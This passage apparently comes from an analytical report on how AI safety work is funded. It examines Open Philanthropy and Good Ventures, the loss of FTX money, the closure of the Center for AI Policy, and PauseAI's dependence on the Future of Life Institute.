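A lasting second funder could have made AI safety funding less concentrated. If the Future Fund had reached the top of its range, $1 billion a year, and kept spending 15 per cent of its money on AI, it would have added $150 million to the $554 million that the main funders gave in 2025. By this rough calculation, Coefficient Giving's share would have been 57 per cent instead of 72. The concentration index would have been 0.38 instead of 0.54, which is equivalent to having 2.6 equal funders instead of 1.8.

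This is close to the best case, and it leaves out where the money came from. FTX had been using its customers' deposits, so the diversity of funding that the field lost had never been secure.

The loss of FTX funding affected groups even where the remaining donors' preferences stayed the same. In *Some comments on recent FTX-related events*, Open Philanthropy acknowledged that the FTX Foundation had quickly become a major funder of many groups, and announced that it would raise the bar for its own grants. Projects that would have barely met the old bar now fell short, and they could no longer apply to FTX's regrantors instead.

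The fund closed at a particularly bad time for campaigners, about three weeks before the release of ChatGPT, when public campaigns about AI were about to become much more practical. Nobody can know whether its regrantors would have paid for the small protests that followed, but an organiser whom Open Philanthropy turned down would have had many more people to ask.

FTX may also have delayed the search for other donors. In the comments on *An update from Good Ventures*, Dustin Moskovitz recalled that when FTX arrived it felt as if "plurality was happening", and that he became fixated on the problem again after FTX collapsed. In the same discussion, Oliver Habryka of Lightcone complained that Open Philanthropy had discouraged his work on the Survival and Flourishing Fund and on Lightspeed Grants, which he designed to help more donors give. Another commenter thought it natural for Jaan Tallinn,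 whose money those programmes distributed, to pay for them. Moskovitz said he was sorry to hear of the discouragement and agreed that dependence on Good Ventures was itself hindering a more varied field.

Coefficient Giving has since attracted other donors, but mostly for other causes. Forbes India reported more than $200 million in outside commitments in 2025, which helped start one fund to reduce lead poisoning and another to promote economic growth.

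### Good Ventures' withdrawals in 2024

The best evidence of how donors' attitudes changed is Good Ventures' decision to stop funding several areas of work. Berger (2024) announced the decision on 14 June 2024 in *An update from Good Ventures*, and Good Ventures published its own statement. The areas made up less than 5 per cent of its annual grantmaking and less than 10 per cent of any one programme. Good Ventures explained that rapid expansion had "stretched us too thin", because its leaders needed time to engage with each new area. It took responsibility for the decision, saying that Open Philanthropy's staff had not made it, and denied that the decision reflected on the value of the work.

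Moskovitz gave a fuller explanation in the comments on Berger's post. He later deleted his account, so his comments no longer carry his name, but other people's replies show which are his. Habryka had guessed that the couple were concerned about their public reputation, or about "weird" work that might cause them other problems. Moskovitz first called this basically right, then withdrew his agreement because readers took it to be only about publicity. He called "PR risk" an "unnecessarily narrow mental frame". He wrote that he also had limited "energy, attention, stress, political influence", which were "more finite than capital".

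His examples support this broader explanation. He had thought about insect welfare for a long time without becoming convinced that it deserved money ahead of chickens, cows and pigs, and he was tired of spending energy on it. His political giving made him anxious about retribution. Research on digital minds asks whether AI systems could have experiences or interests that matter morally. He feared it would make people think AI safety was about machines becoming conscious, as in the *Terminator* films, and so weaken the case for the rest of the field, but he still wanted someone else to fund it.

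The example closest to scandal, which did not involve FTX, began with a 2019 grant from the couple's funder to a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney in San Francisco. Many people in the city blamed Moskovitz, even though the grant was for unrelated work and he had not voted for Boudin. A public clarification helped only a little.

He had once proposed endowing an independent regrantor so that he could tell critics he didn't choose the grants, but his advisers persuaded him that critics would still hold him responsible. This is a serious obstacle to funding controversial campaigns through regranting, at least for a donor who cares what critics think.

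One lesson Moskovitz drew directly from FTX was that having another foundation in the field had not protected his reputation. He wrote that outsiders saw him as "just another 'adherent of SBF's worldview'", referring to Bankman-Fried. Cari Tuna has also put some distance between the couple's giving and effective altruism, telling Forbes India that she prefers to "emphasise the ideas over the label". The couple seem to have become more careful about whom they associate with, which could make them avoid a philosopher or a conference venue as easily as a protest group.

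In a podcast interview that accompanies *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, Habryka said Moskovitz became more concerned about his reputation in mid-2023 or early 2024. He claimed that projects then had to be obviously safe, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. A commenter thought Moskovitz was acting mainly on moral grounds and did not want to support a community that tolerated views he found racist. Moskovitz's own comments partly support this, since he said he did not want to learn that he had paid for a platform for someone he loathed. His motive matters to applicants because a donor who fears bad publicity might still give anonymously, but one who objects on moral grounds would not.

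### Who lost money, and what replaced it

Good Ventures did not publish a list of the areas it was leaving, but commenters named wild animal welfare, invertebrates, digital minds and gene editing. Within AI safety, the withdrawal most clearly hurt digital minds researchers and Lightcone, which runs the web forum LessWrong and an events venue in Berkeley. LessWrong is the main meeting place of the rationalist community, whose members try to reason more accurately and were among the first to worry about AI.

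Pollock, in *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us*, quotes Lightcone as saying that the new rule barred Open Philanthropy from using Good Ventures' money for a group that did almost any "rationality community building", even if this was a small part of its work and the rest deserved funding. With FTX gone as well, Lightcone had lost two of its three biggest funders, leaving only the Survival and Flourishing Fund. To make up part of the difference, habryka (2025), in *Toss a bitcoin to your Lightcone*, asked readers for about $2 million to get Lightcone through the following year.

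Researchers on digital minds waited less time for funding. Macroscopic Ventures already supported work on AI welfare, and in October 2025 Good Ventures became willing to fund the subject again. Good Ventures also agreed to consider more right-of-centre AI policy work, case by case. Berger's organisation did not think these decisions changed much, since it could by then direct promising projects to other donors.

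None of the areas commenters named was public campaigning about AI. The withdrawals show that a donor's discomfort could end support for work the donor's own advisers valued, but they are not evidence of a new policy against protest.

Moskovitz's decisions may have affected groups that never lost a grant. Habryka told him that people had become more afraid to work on unusual ideas. Moskovitz trusted Habryka's knowledge of the community more than his own, and accepted that there was "empirically a chilling effect from my decisions", though he had not intended one. Few major donors have come so close to confirming that people avoid some work because they anticipate a funder's disapproval. But Moskovitz was relying on a critic's impression, and neither man named a project that someone had dropped.

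### Attacks on the funders

If donors avoided protest to protect their reputations, it did not work very well, because the first major attack, in October 2023, was on fellowships and think tanks. The Politico article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023) reported that Open Philanthropy's money was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The three senators who led work on AI legislation under Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity.

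The critics Bordelon quoted had different complaints. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, wanted Congress to deal with existing harms such as bias and misinformation. She feared that fellows and experts worried about extinction would push for licences that only the biggest AI companies could easily obtain. Tim Stretton, who works on congressional oversight at a watchdog group, thought fellows should not work on subjects their funders had an interest in. David Skaggs, a former congressman, objected that the arrangement hid where the fellows' money came from.

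Open Philanthropy's spokesman replied that it had played no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows, and that the rules it favoured would burden the largest companies most. Horizon denied screening applicants for their views on long-term risk. But a document that Open Philanthropy updated in August 2022 said the programme would consider applicants' interest in global catastrophic risks. The document also called for ideological diversity and required no particular worldview, so it suggests a preference for applicants with that interest more than a test of belief.

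The criticism soon spread. In a Fortune newsletter, Lazzaro (2023) described the influence as covert. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, retold the story as one about a "left-wing billionaire-backed" organisation. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* later covered the same fellowships and RAND's influence on President Biden's AI policy. Researchers who wanted more regulation of existing AI and conservatives who distrusted liberal donors were now criticising the same target.

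By November 2025 the attack had reached the White House, where David Sacks blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Sacks was a technology investor and spoke for an administration that opposed most AI regulation, so he had reasons to favor the view that the distrust was artificial.

In early 2026, Fox News, a conservative broadcaster, reported on about $130 million that Open Philanthropy had given for criminal justice reform, including to groups that wanted to cut police budgets. The grants had nothing to do with AI, and the funder had stopped making them in 2021. A spokesperson pointed out that Open Philanthropy had also supported the American Conservative Union, which received $612,000, or about 0.5 per cent of the total. Fox reported this too but focused on the progressive recipients. A campaign group that avoided controversy itself could still be drawn into one over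 its funder's grants to other causes.

Two more attacks followed the calls to slow AI development in the summer of 2026. In one, the Stanford Review, a conservative student paper, alleged that effective altruists had planned the whole campaign. Its evidence included a letter signed by 1,300 employees of AI companies and supported by two non-profits, and the publicity around Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. It linked the people involved through old jobs, romantic relationships and forum accounts. Such links are easy to find in a small field and do not show that anyone followed a common plan. The Wall Street Journal's interview with Coxon appeared 18 minutes before he announced his resignation online, which suggests that someone had organised the publicity, but not that a donor had.

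The Stanford Review also noted that one of the letter's organisers had been a director at Longview, which it said had received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund. He joined Longview in 2024, more than a year after the fund had closed. The connection is irrelevant to the letter, but it shows that opponents can use a group's association with FTX against it long after the fund closed.

The Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) mainly targeted proposals to place independent safety evaluators inside AI companies. The foundation campaigns against what it calls the "censorship industry" and portrayed evaluators, their donors and subsidised journalists as that industry's successors. One of its main examples was METR, which tests how capable and dangerous AI models are.

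Most of these attacks were on insider work, and the critics' most persuasive complaint was about secrecy. Bordelon described a RAND researcher who had shared a licensing proposal with about 40 congressional staff and asked them to keep it off the public internet. RAND said this was because the draft was not final. Marches are public, so they don't invite this suspicion, although their funding might. Protest has other reputational risks, such as blame for violence like the April 2026 attack on the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

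Someone in the 2024 discussion had pointed out that most bad press about effective altruism concerned areas that Good Ventures was keeping. Moskovitz expected plenty more criticism, but replied that he belonged to the "'less is less' school of PR". Making fewer controversial grants may well have prevented some attacks. The rise in attacks by 2026 does not show that he was wrong, because AI had become a much bigger political issue by then.

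### Whether FTX made donors cautious

The collapse of FTX cannot have started Open Philanthropy's reluctance to alarm the public, since Karnofsky had explained it in print in 2016. It could still have deepened that reluctance, and Moskovitz's remark about Bankman-Fried's worldview suggests that it probably made Moskovitz somewhat more cautious in general. Pollock guessed that Good Ventures had stopped funding Lightcone because of the fallout from FTX. Habryka's dates are no stronger as evidence, because the change he described came at least six months after the collapse, and the later part of his range also follows Bordelon's article.

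Open Philanthropy's grants are harder to reconcile with the idea that FTX's collapse made funders afraid of advocacy. It recommended a communications grant nine months after the collapse and later supported advocacy groups. Its funding moved towards advocacy, though it might have moved further without the scandal, because ChatGPT had by then made public debate about AI unavoidable.

Other donors reacted differently. Tallinn's fund belonged to the same community and faced much of the same embarrassment, yet by 2025 it had publicly supported several lobbying groups. A donor's existing priorities therefore seem to have mattered more than the FTX scandal.

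A commenter in *Politico article on Open Phil, Horizon Fellowship and EA* cited the campaigner Holly Elmore's view that many effective altruist institutions would not fund public advocacy for a pause because it could jeopardise their influence. Institutions with that worry would have had the same reason to refuse her even if FTX had never existed. The collapse probably mattered to campaigners more by removing a possible funder than by changing the remaining funder's view of protest.

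## The closure of the Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy lobbied Congress openly for binding laws on AI safety, and closed in June 2025 when it ran out of money. Its staff met officials in private, as other Washington lobbyists do, but told them that AI could cause human extinction and asked for stricter rules than most policy institutes did. The Center fell between a protest group and a quiet think tank, so donors' reasons for refusing to fund it help show which kinds of advocacy they would support.

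### What the Center did

The Center launched in June 2023 with Thomas Larsen as chief executive. According to its launch announcement, *Introducing the Center for AI Policy*, its founders wanted governments to build the capacity to hold back unsafe AI for several years, which they thought might be necessary. Its first money came from private donors and Lightspeed Grants, which Tallinn funded. Larsen left in spring 2024. Jason Green-Lowe, a lawyer who had joined to write legislation, was executive director when the Center closed.

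The Center, a 501(c)(4), averaged about six staff before growing to ten in January 2025. It needed $1.6 million a year to keep all ten. Two lobbyists covered all 535 members of Congress and about 250 committees and subcommittees.

The Center's main product was a draft bill, the Responsible AI Act, published in April 2024. The bill would require developers of the most advanced AI models to get private safety audits, and a small federal office would check the audits and could block a model's release. The largest data centres would have to meet security standards and know who their customers were. Wholesalers would report sales of 100 or more specialised AI chips in a quarter. People who had together lost at least $1 billion in an AI disaster could sue, and the government would gain limited emergency powers. In April 2025 the Center revised the bill to appeal to Republicans, relying more on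 private auditors and less on officials.

The bill did not call for a pause in AI development, though it would have made one easier to enforce. Green-Lowe found that congressional staff gave him blank stares when he talked about a pause but invited him back when he talked about audits. If his account is right, the Center moderated its demands to suit Congress, not its donors. Someone comparing its bill with PauseAI's demands could easily mistake the difference for a funder's influence.

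By May 2025 the Center had held 406 meetings with congressional staff and 20 events, and mainstream news outlets had featured it 46 times. It had brought teams from 14 universities to Capitol Hill to demonstrate AI risks. Green-Lowe reported that three congressional offices had accepted its edits to their bills, for example to give a safety office more power. None of those bills passed, and he could not name the offices without breaking Washington's norms of confidentiality. The Center endorsed about a dozen other bills, and three of the sponsors quoted the Center in press releases. It was the only listed endorser of a bill to develop customer checks for laboratories that sell synthetic DNA.

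Most of these figures measure activity. Green-Lowe later put the movement's spending on the Center at $2 million, or about $4,900 per meeting if all of it is counted toward the meetings. Whether that was good value depends on what the staff who attended did afterwards. In a discussion under his essay *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, Green-Lowe explained that the strategy was mainly to have a bill and contacts ready for a crisis that would make Congress want to act. The Center closed before such a crisis occurred, so the strategy was never tested.

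### How the money ran out

In 2024 the Center found hiring harder than fundraising. Several donors gave six-figure sums after a half-hour video call, and Green-Lowe estimated that it took 80 hours to find a new employee but one hour to raise a year's salary. In 2025 its funding fell by more than half. Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic Ventures, the Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and two individuals all declined to fund it. By May it had about $150,000 left, enough for roughly five weeks.

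Of the funders that turned down the Center for AI Policy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund had supported it before, but Open Philanthropy apparently never had, and the Long-Term Future Fund had already rejected it in March 2024. The Center laid off most of its staff and kept a small reserve to review bills confidentially and support a grassroots network. It estimated that restarting would take about $150,000 a month for at least six months, or $900,000.

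Green-Lowe published the letters he had received. The most informative came from Open Philanthropy, whose staff wrote that the Center's "counterfactual impact does not clear our especially high bar" for 501(c)(4) advocacy groups. They said money for such groups was scarce because of their less favourable tax treatment and "heightened sensitivities". They praised the Center's policy ideas and, to some extent, its education of policymakers and early grassroots work, all of which an ordinary charity could do. But they doubted its "political aptitudes" and thought its lobbying record was too weak.

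Open Philanthropy therefore objected to this particular group and also set a higher standard for its kind of work. Within insider work, it would readily pay experts to develop policies and explain them to officials, but it needed much more persuading to pay people to ask lawmakers for votes.

The tax rules were already affecting how the Center organised itself. When it closed, the Center was setting up a sister charity, which one donor had pledged money for but the IRS had not yet approved. This is a small example of funding changing a group's structure, though there is no sign that the Center gave up lobbying to get the money.

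The other donors gave less detail. Longview thought the Center was doing good work, but had more promising opportunities in AI policy than its donors could fund. One manager at the Long-Term Future Fund worried that the Center was blurring the danger of extinction with ordinary AI failures to gain influence, so at least one funder wanted the Center to be more outspoken. Another manager there, who had previously worked at the Center, thought political advocacy was generally unpromising.

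The donors who refused to fund the Center may not have judged it independently. An adviser to the Survival and Flourishing Fund admitted to "mainly deferring to what DC people told me", and other donors also mentioned what third parties had told them. If they all asked the same few people in Washington, the many refusals may represent only a few separate opinions, and would be weaker evidence against the Center than the same number of independent judgments.

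### Green-Lowe's critique of the grantmakers

In May and June 2025, Green-Lowe published seven essays arguing that the field should move money from research to advocacy, since by his count the field had more than three researchers for every advocate. In the last two, he blamed funders' preference for research on their staff's backgrounds and methods.

He began by using LinkedIn profiles and official biographies to take a census of the people who worked on AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic Ventures, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He counted someone as an expert in political advocacy if they had worked full-time in politics or government for several years, including in a job that involved persuading people to adopt a political position. Someone with an unclear record or about two to four years of advocacy counted as half an expert,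 and someone with about one year counted as 15 per cent of one.

He found one expert, five borderline cases and ten people with a little experience, and counted these as 1 + 2.5 + 1.5 = 5 experts. Another fifteen people had mainly done research. He added half of each borderline case and half of three of the people with a little experience, which gave 15 + 2.5 + 1.5 = 19 researchers, or nearly four for every expert.

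The ratio depends heavily on the five borderline cases, which included jobs that Longview had advertised but not yet filled. Counting all five as advocacy experts gives 16.5 researchers to 7.5 advocacy experts, or 2.2 to one. Counting them all as researchers gives 21.5 to 2.5, or 8.6 to one. Green-Lowe also classed some recent graduates as researchers, and he had to leave out the Survival and Flourishing Fund's anonymous advisers. Researchers outnumber advocacy experts either way, so his basic observation is probably right.

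It is harder to show that these backgrounds caused the refusals. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Green-Lowe rated above average for political experience, was the institution that had supported the Center. That support fits his theory, but a simpler explanation is that Tallinn wants restrictions on AI. Funders also consulted outside experts, though Green-Lowe thought many were too junior and that grantmakers could ignore them without consequence.

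Green-Lowe found no one on these teams who had chosen grants at a foundation outside effective altruism. Longview employed a former head of nuclear security grants at the Carnegie Corporation, but he worked on a different cause. Green-Lowe thought this inexperience explained the funders' informal methods. He had spent five years helping to run grant competitions for homelessness services, in which judges scored applicants against a published list of criteria. For example, a rehousing programme could earn up to three points for enrolling clients in health insurance and up to eight for providing as many apartments as it had promised.

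AI safety funders published some criteria, but nothing so precise. Open Philanthropy listed six considerations, including an applicant's track record and cost-effectiveness, but said it weighed them "holistically". Managers at the Long-Term Future Fund scored applications from −5 to +5 without saying what earned a point. Longview published some of the questions it asked, but not how much weight it gave each one.

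One grantmaker objected that groups would game any fixed targets, perhaps by arranging hundreds of meetings with junior congressional staff. Green-Lowe replied that funders could also score the quality of the meetings and override the total when it was misleading. That would help a funder choose between two lobbying groups, but choosing between a lobbying group and a research institute is harder because it requires estimating how much each reduces the risk of catastrophe. Grantmakers who prefer research could build that preference into a scoring sheet, although applicants could then see and dispute it.

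Green-Lowe sent drafts of both essays to the five funders a week before publication. Several corrected factual errors, but he felt none answered his main criticisms. One grantmaker warned that complaining in public could make it harder to recruit people with political experience. Funders have good reasons not to discuss an applicant's weaknesses in public, so they may have had answers they did not share.

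### Whether advocacy is riskier than research

A former member of the Center's staff described a more principled reason for funders' caution, which is that failed advocacy can turn AI into a partisan issue or lock in a bad law, while failed research usually wastes only effort. This resembles Muehlhauser's worry about policies that might do harm, and it would justify a higher standard for lobbying even if every grantmaker had worked in Congress.

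Green-Lowe answered in *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* that bipartisan advocacy is harmless if advocates insist on sponsors from both parties. He also thought that some rules, such as requiring a second opinion before a company releases a very expensive model, would clearly be better than no rules. A commenter replied that advocates had already set Republicans against AI regulation without behaving like partisans. They had taken technical proposals to the Biden administration because it was in power, and Republicans turned against regulation once the administration acted on the proposals. Green-Lowe doubted that the opposition would last and blamed it on the decision to work through an executive order, which needed no Republican votes.

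"Harmless" is too strong, since a law with support from both parties can still be badly designed. But the commenter's example also weakens the case for treating advocacy as uniquely risky, because the people who may have caused the backlash were experts advising officials, the kind of work Open Philanthropy had funded for years. If quiet advice can also cause a backlash, funders should hold it to a similar standard as advocacy once it leads to government action.

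### Other explanations for the refusals

Larsen's departure may have hurt the Center's funding more than any dislike of lobbying did. He left less than a year after founding it. Green-Lowe said that Larsen found political change harder than he expected, doubted that the Center could succeed in the time left before superintelligence, and wanted to do more research and writing. One commenter guessed that donors had given easily because they knew and trusted Larsen. Green-Lowe agreed that this was the most important part of the story and complained that funders had relied far too heavily on personal trust. This fits poorly with his claim that they refused the Center out of a bias towards research, since they would have had the same bias when Larsen was in charge.

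The former staff member also wrote that the Center had hired too quickly, put people in unsuitable roles and lacked a clear direction, which contributed to two founding members leaving. When he began his account, he believed that funders broadly opposed advocacy. After talking to people who knew the funders, he concluded that most were open to it but held it to too high a standard, and that the Center's own mistakes had mattered more than he had thought. He had reason to blame the funders, so his change of mind deserves some weight.

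Hostile press does not explain why the Center's funding fell when it did. A commenter on Green-Lowe's appeal suggested that coverage such as Politico's had frightened donors, but Politico's article appeared in October 2023, and the Center still raised money easily in 2024. The publicity may have contributed to the "heightened sensitivities" that Open Philanthropy mentioned.

Donors also found it hard to check what the Center had achieved, because its most valuable claimed results, the edits to three bills, were secret. Another commenter warned that a group that every major funder has rejected is usually a bad bet, because funders often know things they would rather not publish. Green-Lowe replied that he would probably have accepted their judgement if anyone had told him whom the Center had offended or which of its proposals were unrealistic. One individual donor gave $10,000 anyway, guessing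 that institutions were too wary of politics.

The funders said other groups would use the money better. That may be true, but in a separate exchange Green-Lowe doubted that they had more than a "vibes-based metric" for deciding which groups were better. Funders may also undervalue having several groups make the same case. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* criticizes them for treating repetition as redundant, even though most influential policymakers have, by its estimate, never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. A funder that gave a new lobbying group little credit for repeating what others had already told Congress would judge the group's counterfactual impact to be low, however well the group did its job.

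### How to tell a judgement from a bias

The grant to Americans for Responsible Innovation shows that Open Philanthropy's donors were willing to fund some lobbying. But that group also works on AI's present harms, and Green-Lowe associated it with more moderate bills, such as funding for voluntary standards. So funders may still have disliked lobbying for binding rules, or lobbying that openly mentioned extinction.

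Groups more similar to the Center would make a better comparison. The AI Policy Network had lobbied Congress since early 2024 and spoke openly about superintelligence, while the Secure AI Project promoted binding safety bills in California and New York. Both were seeking money later in 2025. If the funders that refused the Center supported these groups in the same months, they probably had doubts about the Center itself. If they refused all three despite good lobbying records, they were more likely biased against the groups' tactics or demands. The published grant records are too incomplete to show which explanation is right.

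Internal ratings would be even more useful. An "especially high bar" for 501(c)(4) groups means Open Philanthropy could reject a lobbying group even if it would have funded an equally promising research institute. Its staff could check whether this happened to the Center by comparing the Center's rating with those of the research groups they approved that spring. Open Philanthropy hired an experienced political specialist in April 2025, shortly after rejecting the Center. If similar applications did better once she was helping to judge them, Green-Lowe's theory about grantmakers' backgrounds would look much stronger.

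## PauseAI and the donors behind public campaigns

PauseAI campaigns among the public, with a blunter message than the one the Center for AI Policy took to Congress. Its volunteers march, hand out leaflets and write to their representatives to demand an international treaty that would halt the development of more powerful general-purpose AI. Open Philanthropy's published grants include nothing for this work. The Future of Life Institute and some individuals funded it, which left the campaigners nearly as dependent on one donor as the rest of the field was.

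Three organisations share the name PauseAI. The first is a Dutch foundation that grew out of a group Joep Meindertsma started in Utrecht in May 2023. It now coordinates national groups in more than 15 countries, including PauseAI UK. PauseAI US, Holly Elmore's charity, has separate leadership and finances.

### Who paid for PauseAI

PauseAI received about €715,000 between its founding and the end of 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *PauseAI*. The Future of Life Institute gave €422,961 of this (59 per cent), all in 2025, according to PauseAI's funding page.

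Greg Colbourn also gave his own money and tried to bring in other donors. In *Funding circle aimed at slowing down AI*, he proposed a group whose members would each contribute about $100,000 and evaluate applications together. Members could reduce or withdraw their contributions after reading one another's evaluations. That made joining less risky for donors, but a campaign couldn't have planned around money that might be withdrawn late in the process.

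Excluding the institute's grant, PauseAI raised about €292,000 in its first 32 months, or roughly €110,000 a year. An undated PauseAI roadmap, probably written before most of the institute's money arrived, describes a group with about €90,000 in the bank and almost no paid staff. The group also had $10,000 a month in free advertising from Google. Google offers this credit to eligible non-profits generally, so it was not a sign of support for PauseAI, which protests against Google's AI laboratory.

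This fits selection by a dominant funder, since the group kept its tactics without Open Philanthropy's money but stayed small.

PauseAI was still financially insecure after the institute's grant. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, a June 2026 appeal for money, its chief executive, Fournes, warned that the group's money would run out in October. A later gift added about two months. Fournes put PauseAI's total budget since 2023 at less than $600,000. He asked for $300,000 a year to survive, about $1 million to carry out its plans, or $3.5 million to expand much faster. The largest sum is about a third of 1 per cent of what Coefficient Giving expected to spend in 2026.

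Donors had reasons to hesitate besides a dislike of protest. One potential donor thought PauseAI's strategy was nearly the best available but had not given, because the group does not operate in the United States or China, where companies develop the most advanced AI. PauseAI's members reply that a treaty needs support from many countries, and that accepting a smaller country's proposal is less likely to look like surrender to the United States or China. But nobody knows how much pressure in France or Australia affects the US government's decisions. The donor's objection would also apply equally to a think tank outside the United States and China.

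A sympathetic reader noted that the Future of Life Institute's public statement against building superintelligence had attracted far more support than a similar one from PauseAI, which suggested that people who agreed with PauseAI did not want to be associated with it. Fournes answered that collecting signatures is easier than training people who will keep campaigning, as PauseAI does. He also said that ControlAI, another group with a large public following, had a budget about ten times PauseAI's. A donor who wants public pressure on AI companies could therefore fund one of the other groups instead.

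### PauseAI US and its shortfall in 2024

PauseAI US began with smaller gifts. In *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election*, Elmore recalls that she left her previous job after receiving donations of about $400 to $10,000 from members of Giving What We Can, who pledge part of their income to charity. She had not yet set up a charity, so the donors were people who did not need a tax deduction. She also received a personal grant from Lightspeed Grants, which distributed Jaan Tallinn's money.

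PauseAI US received nothing from the main 2024 round of Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund, which left the group short of money for the following year. Tallinn wants restrictions on AI, and Elmore counted his fund among her group's supporters, so campaigners could not rely even on a donor who shared their aims.

Elmore appealed to readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, who were voting on how to divide a pot of donations. She argued that small sums would matter more to PauseAI US than to an established fund, because many common sources of charitable money exclude political groups.

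PauseAI US had revenue of $288,319 that year. Grantable's *Pauseai Us* lists a $100,000 grant from Manifold for Charity, the non-profit behind Manifund, to support the group until mid-2025. This was 35 per cent of that revenue, but Manifund passes on money from many people, so the grant may not reflect one donor's decision.

Elmore has said that her group's funding is healthier and more varied than that of charities dependent on Open Philanthropy. The 2024 figures are consistent with this, but the balance may have changed since. Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026) announces $200,000 to raise public awareness and organise supporters, equal to 69 per cent of the group's 2024 revenue.

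PauseAI US also seeks much smaller amounts, such as the $10,000 it requested for two years of software that helps supporters contact their representatives. It offered to publicise the name of anyone who paid for the software.

Tax law helps PauseAI US in at least one respect. A reader considering a gift to one of the two organisations kept most of their money in a donor-advised fund, which can easily give to an American charity like PauseAI US but not to a Dutch foundation like PauseAI. They leaned towards PauseAI because they thought it was more effective, but would have chosen the American group if its work had seemed equally good. Legal form could also decide where other donors give when they care little about which group gets the money.

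### The fortunes behind the campaigns

The Future of Life Institute can afford to fund campaigns because of one gift. Longterm Wiki reports that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave it $665.8 million in cryptocurrency in 2021. The institute later turned part of the gift into an endowment.

The Future of Life Institute still depends on a single source of funding. Its *Financial Statements* show revenue of $45.4 million in 2025, of which $45.2 million came from the Lightcone Foundation, a related non-profit whose board includes the institute's executive director (not Lightcone Infrastructure, the group behind LessWrong). All other donors together gave $36,821. The accounts do not mention Buterin, but the institute says on its website that it covered the gap between its income and its spending with funds it treats as an endowment. Most of the money therefore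 probably came from Buterin's gift.

Buterin made the gift two years before the institute's open letter and before PauseAI existed, so it is weak evidence of his opinion of either. The institute's leaders chose to spend the money on campaigns. In their 2023 letter, they argued that companies should develop powerful AI only once they were confident they could manage the risks. The letter gathered more than 33,000 signatures. The grant to PauseAI US supports a similar message, that nobody should build powerful AI systems "until we know how to keep them safe".

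Tallinn made his first fortune from Skype and later invested in AI companies, including Anthropic. He also helped found the institute, so it and the Survival and Flourishing Fund are not entirely independent sources of money. The fund has given the institute $500,000, according to the EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute*.

The institute once took money from Open Philanthropy too. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute* lists general support of $100,000 in 2017, $250,000 in 2018, $100,000 in 2019 and $176,000 in 2020. By mid-2022 its grants to the institute totaled about $1.9 million, while Buterin gave about 350 times that amount.

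The institute's history is therefore a rough test of whether a group campaigns more freely once it no longer needs the dominant funder. It became more confrontational after 2021, most obviously with the 2023 letter, but ChatGPT's release in the same period also gave it much more to campaign about. It had already released *Slaughterbots*, a widely watched film against autonomous weapons, in 2017, and Open Philanthropy increased its support the next year. Open Philanthropy was evidently willing to give general support to a group that campaigned in public, at least when the campaign concerned weapons and not AI research as a whole. The clear effects of Buterin's gift were on the scale of the institute's work and its ability to fund other campaigners.

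The institute's legal form also gives it more freedom to fund lobbying than Good Ventures has. According to its accounts, it is a charity but not a private foundation, so the penalty tax on foundations' lobbying grants does not apply to it.

### How dependent the campaigners are

| Organisation | Money | Largest documented source | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | About €715,000 received by the end of 2025 | Future of Life Institute | 59% or more |
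| PauseAI US | $288,319 in revenue, 2024 | Manifold for Charity | 35% |
| PauseAI UK | About £100,000 a year in costs, to mid-2026 | PauseAI | 100% |
| Future of Life Institute | $45.4 million in revenue, 2025 | Lightcone Foundation | 99.6% |

The concentration measure used earlier for the whole field is the sum of the squares of the donors' shares. The institute has provided 59% of PauseAI's income over its whole history, which adds 0.59², or 0.35, to the sum. The total would be close to 0.35 if thousands of people gave the rest, and 0.52 if one other donor gave it all. Dividing 1 by these totals gives the equivalent of between 1.9 and 2.9 equal donors, against 1.8 for the field in 2025. This range understates how concentrated PauseAI's funding was in 2025, when the institute's share must have been higher.

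PauseAI would lose most of its income if the institute stopped funding it, but the institute would be little affected. At the average exchange rate for 2025, about $1.13 to the euro, the grant to PauseAI was worth about $480,000, or 1.8 per cent of the $26.7 million that the institute gave to other charities that year. The institute also spent $5.8 million on its own marketing and communications, about twelve times as much as it gave PauseAI.

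PauseAI UK is one step further removed from the Future of Life Institute. Miller, who directs the group, reports in *One Year of PauseAI UK* that it got 63 British politicians to sign an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments, and helped organise a London march of about 300 people in February 2026. PauseAI paid all of the group's costs, including staff, but could do so only until the end of June 2026, and Miller reported that the group had no funding after that. A decision at the Future of Life Institute could therefore have closed a British group that the institute did not fund directly.

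Some national groups have other support. PauseAI France has more than a hundred paying members and its own staff, and PauseAI Australia's volunteers say they could carry on if the international body closed. Membership fees make a campaign answer to its supporters instead of a donor. But fees are unlikely to replace a large grant soon, since a hundred people would each have to pay £1,000 a year to cover PauseAI UK's costs.

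### Whether the money changed the campaign

PauseAI became more professional around the time of the institute's large grant. In December 2025 it replaced a leadership group of about twenty people with a small paid team that reports to a board. National groups now sign a code of conduct and use the name under a licence that PauseAI can withdraw. A sociologist would expect foundation money to bring changes like these.

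But the earlier roadmap shows that PauseAI wanted to hire professionals before it could afford them. It planned to hire an organising director with its existing money. Another €200,000 would have paid for social media and video staff, and €600,000 for directors of campaigns, press and policy. The grant probably helped PauseAI carry out plans it already had.

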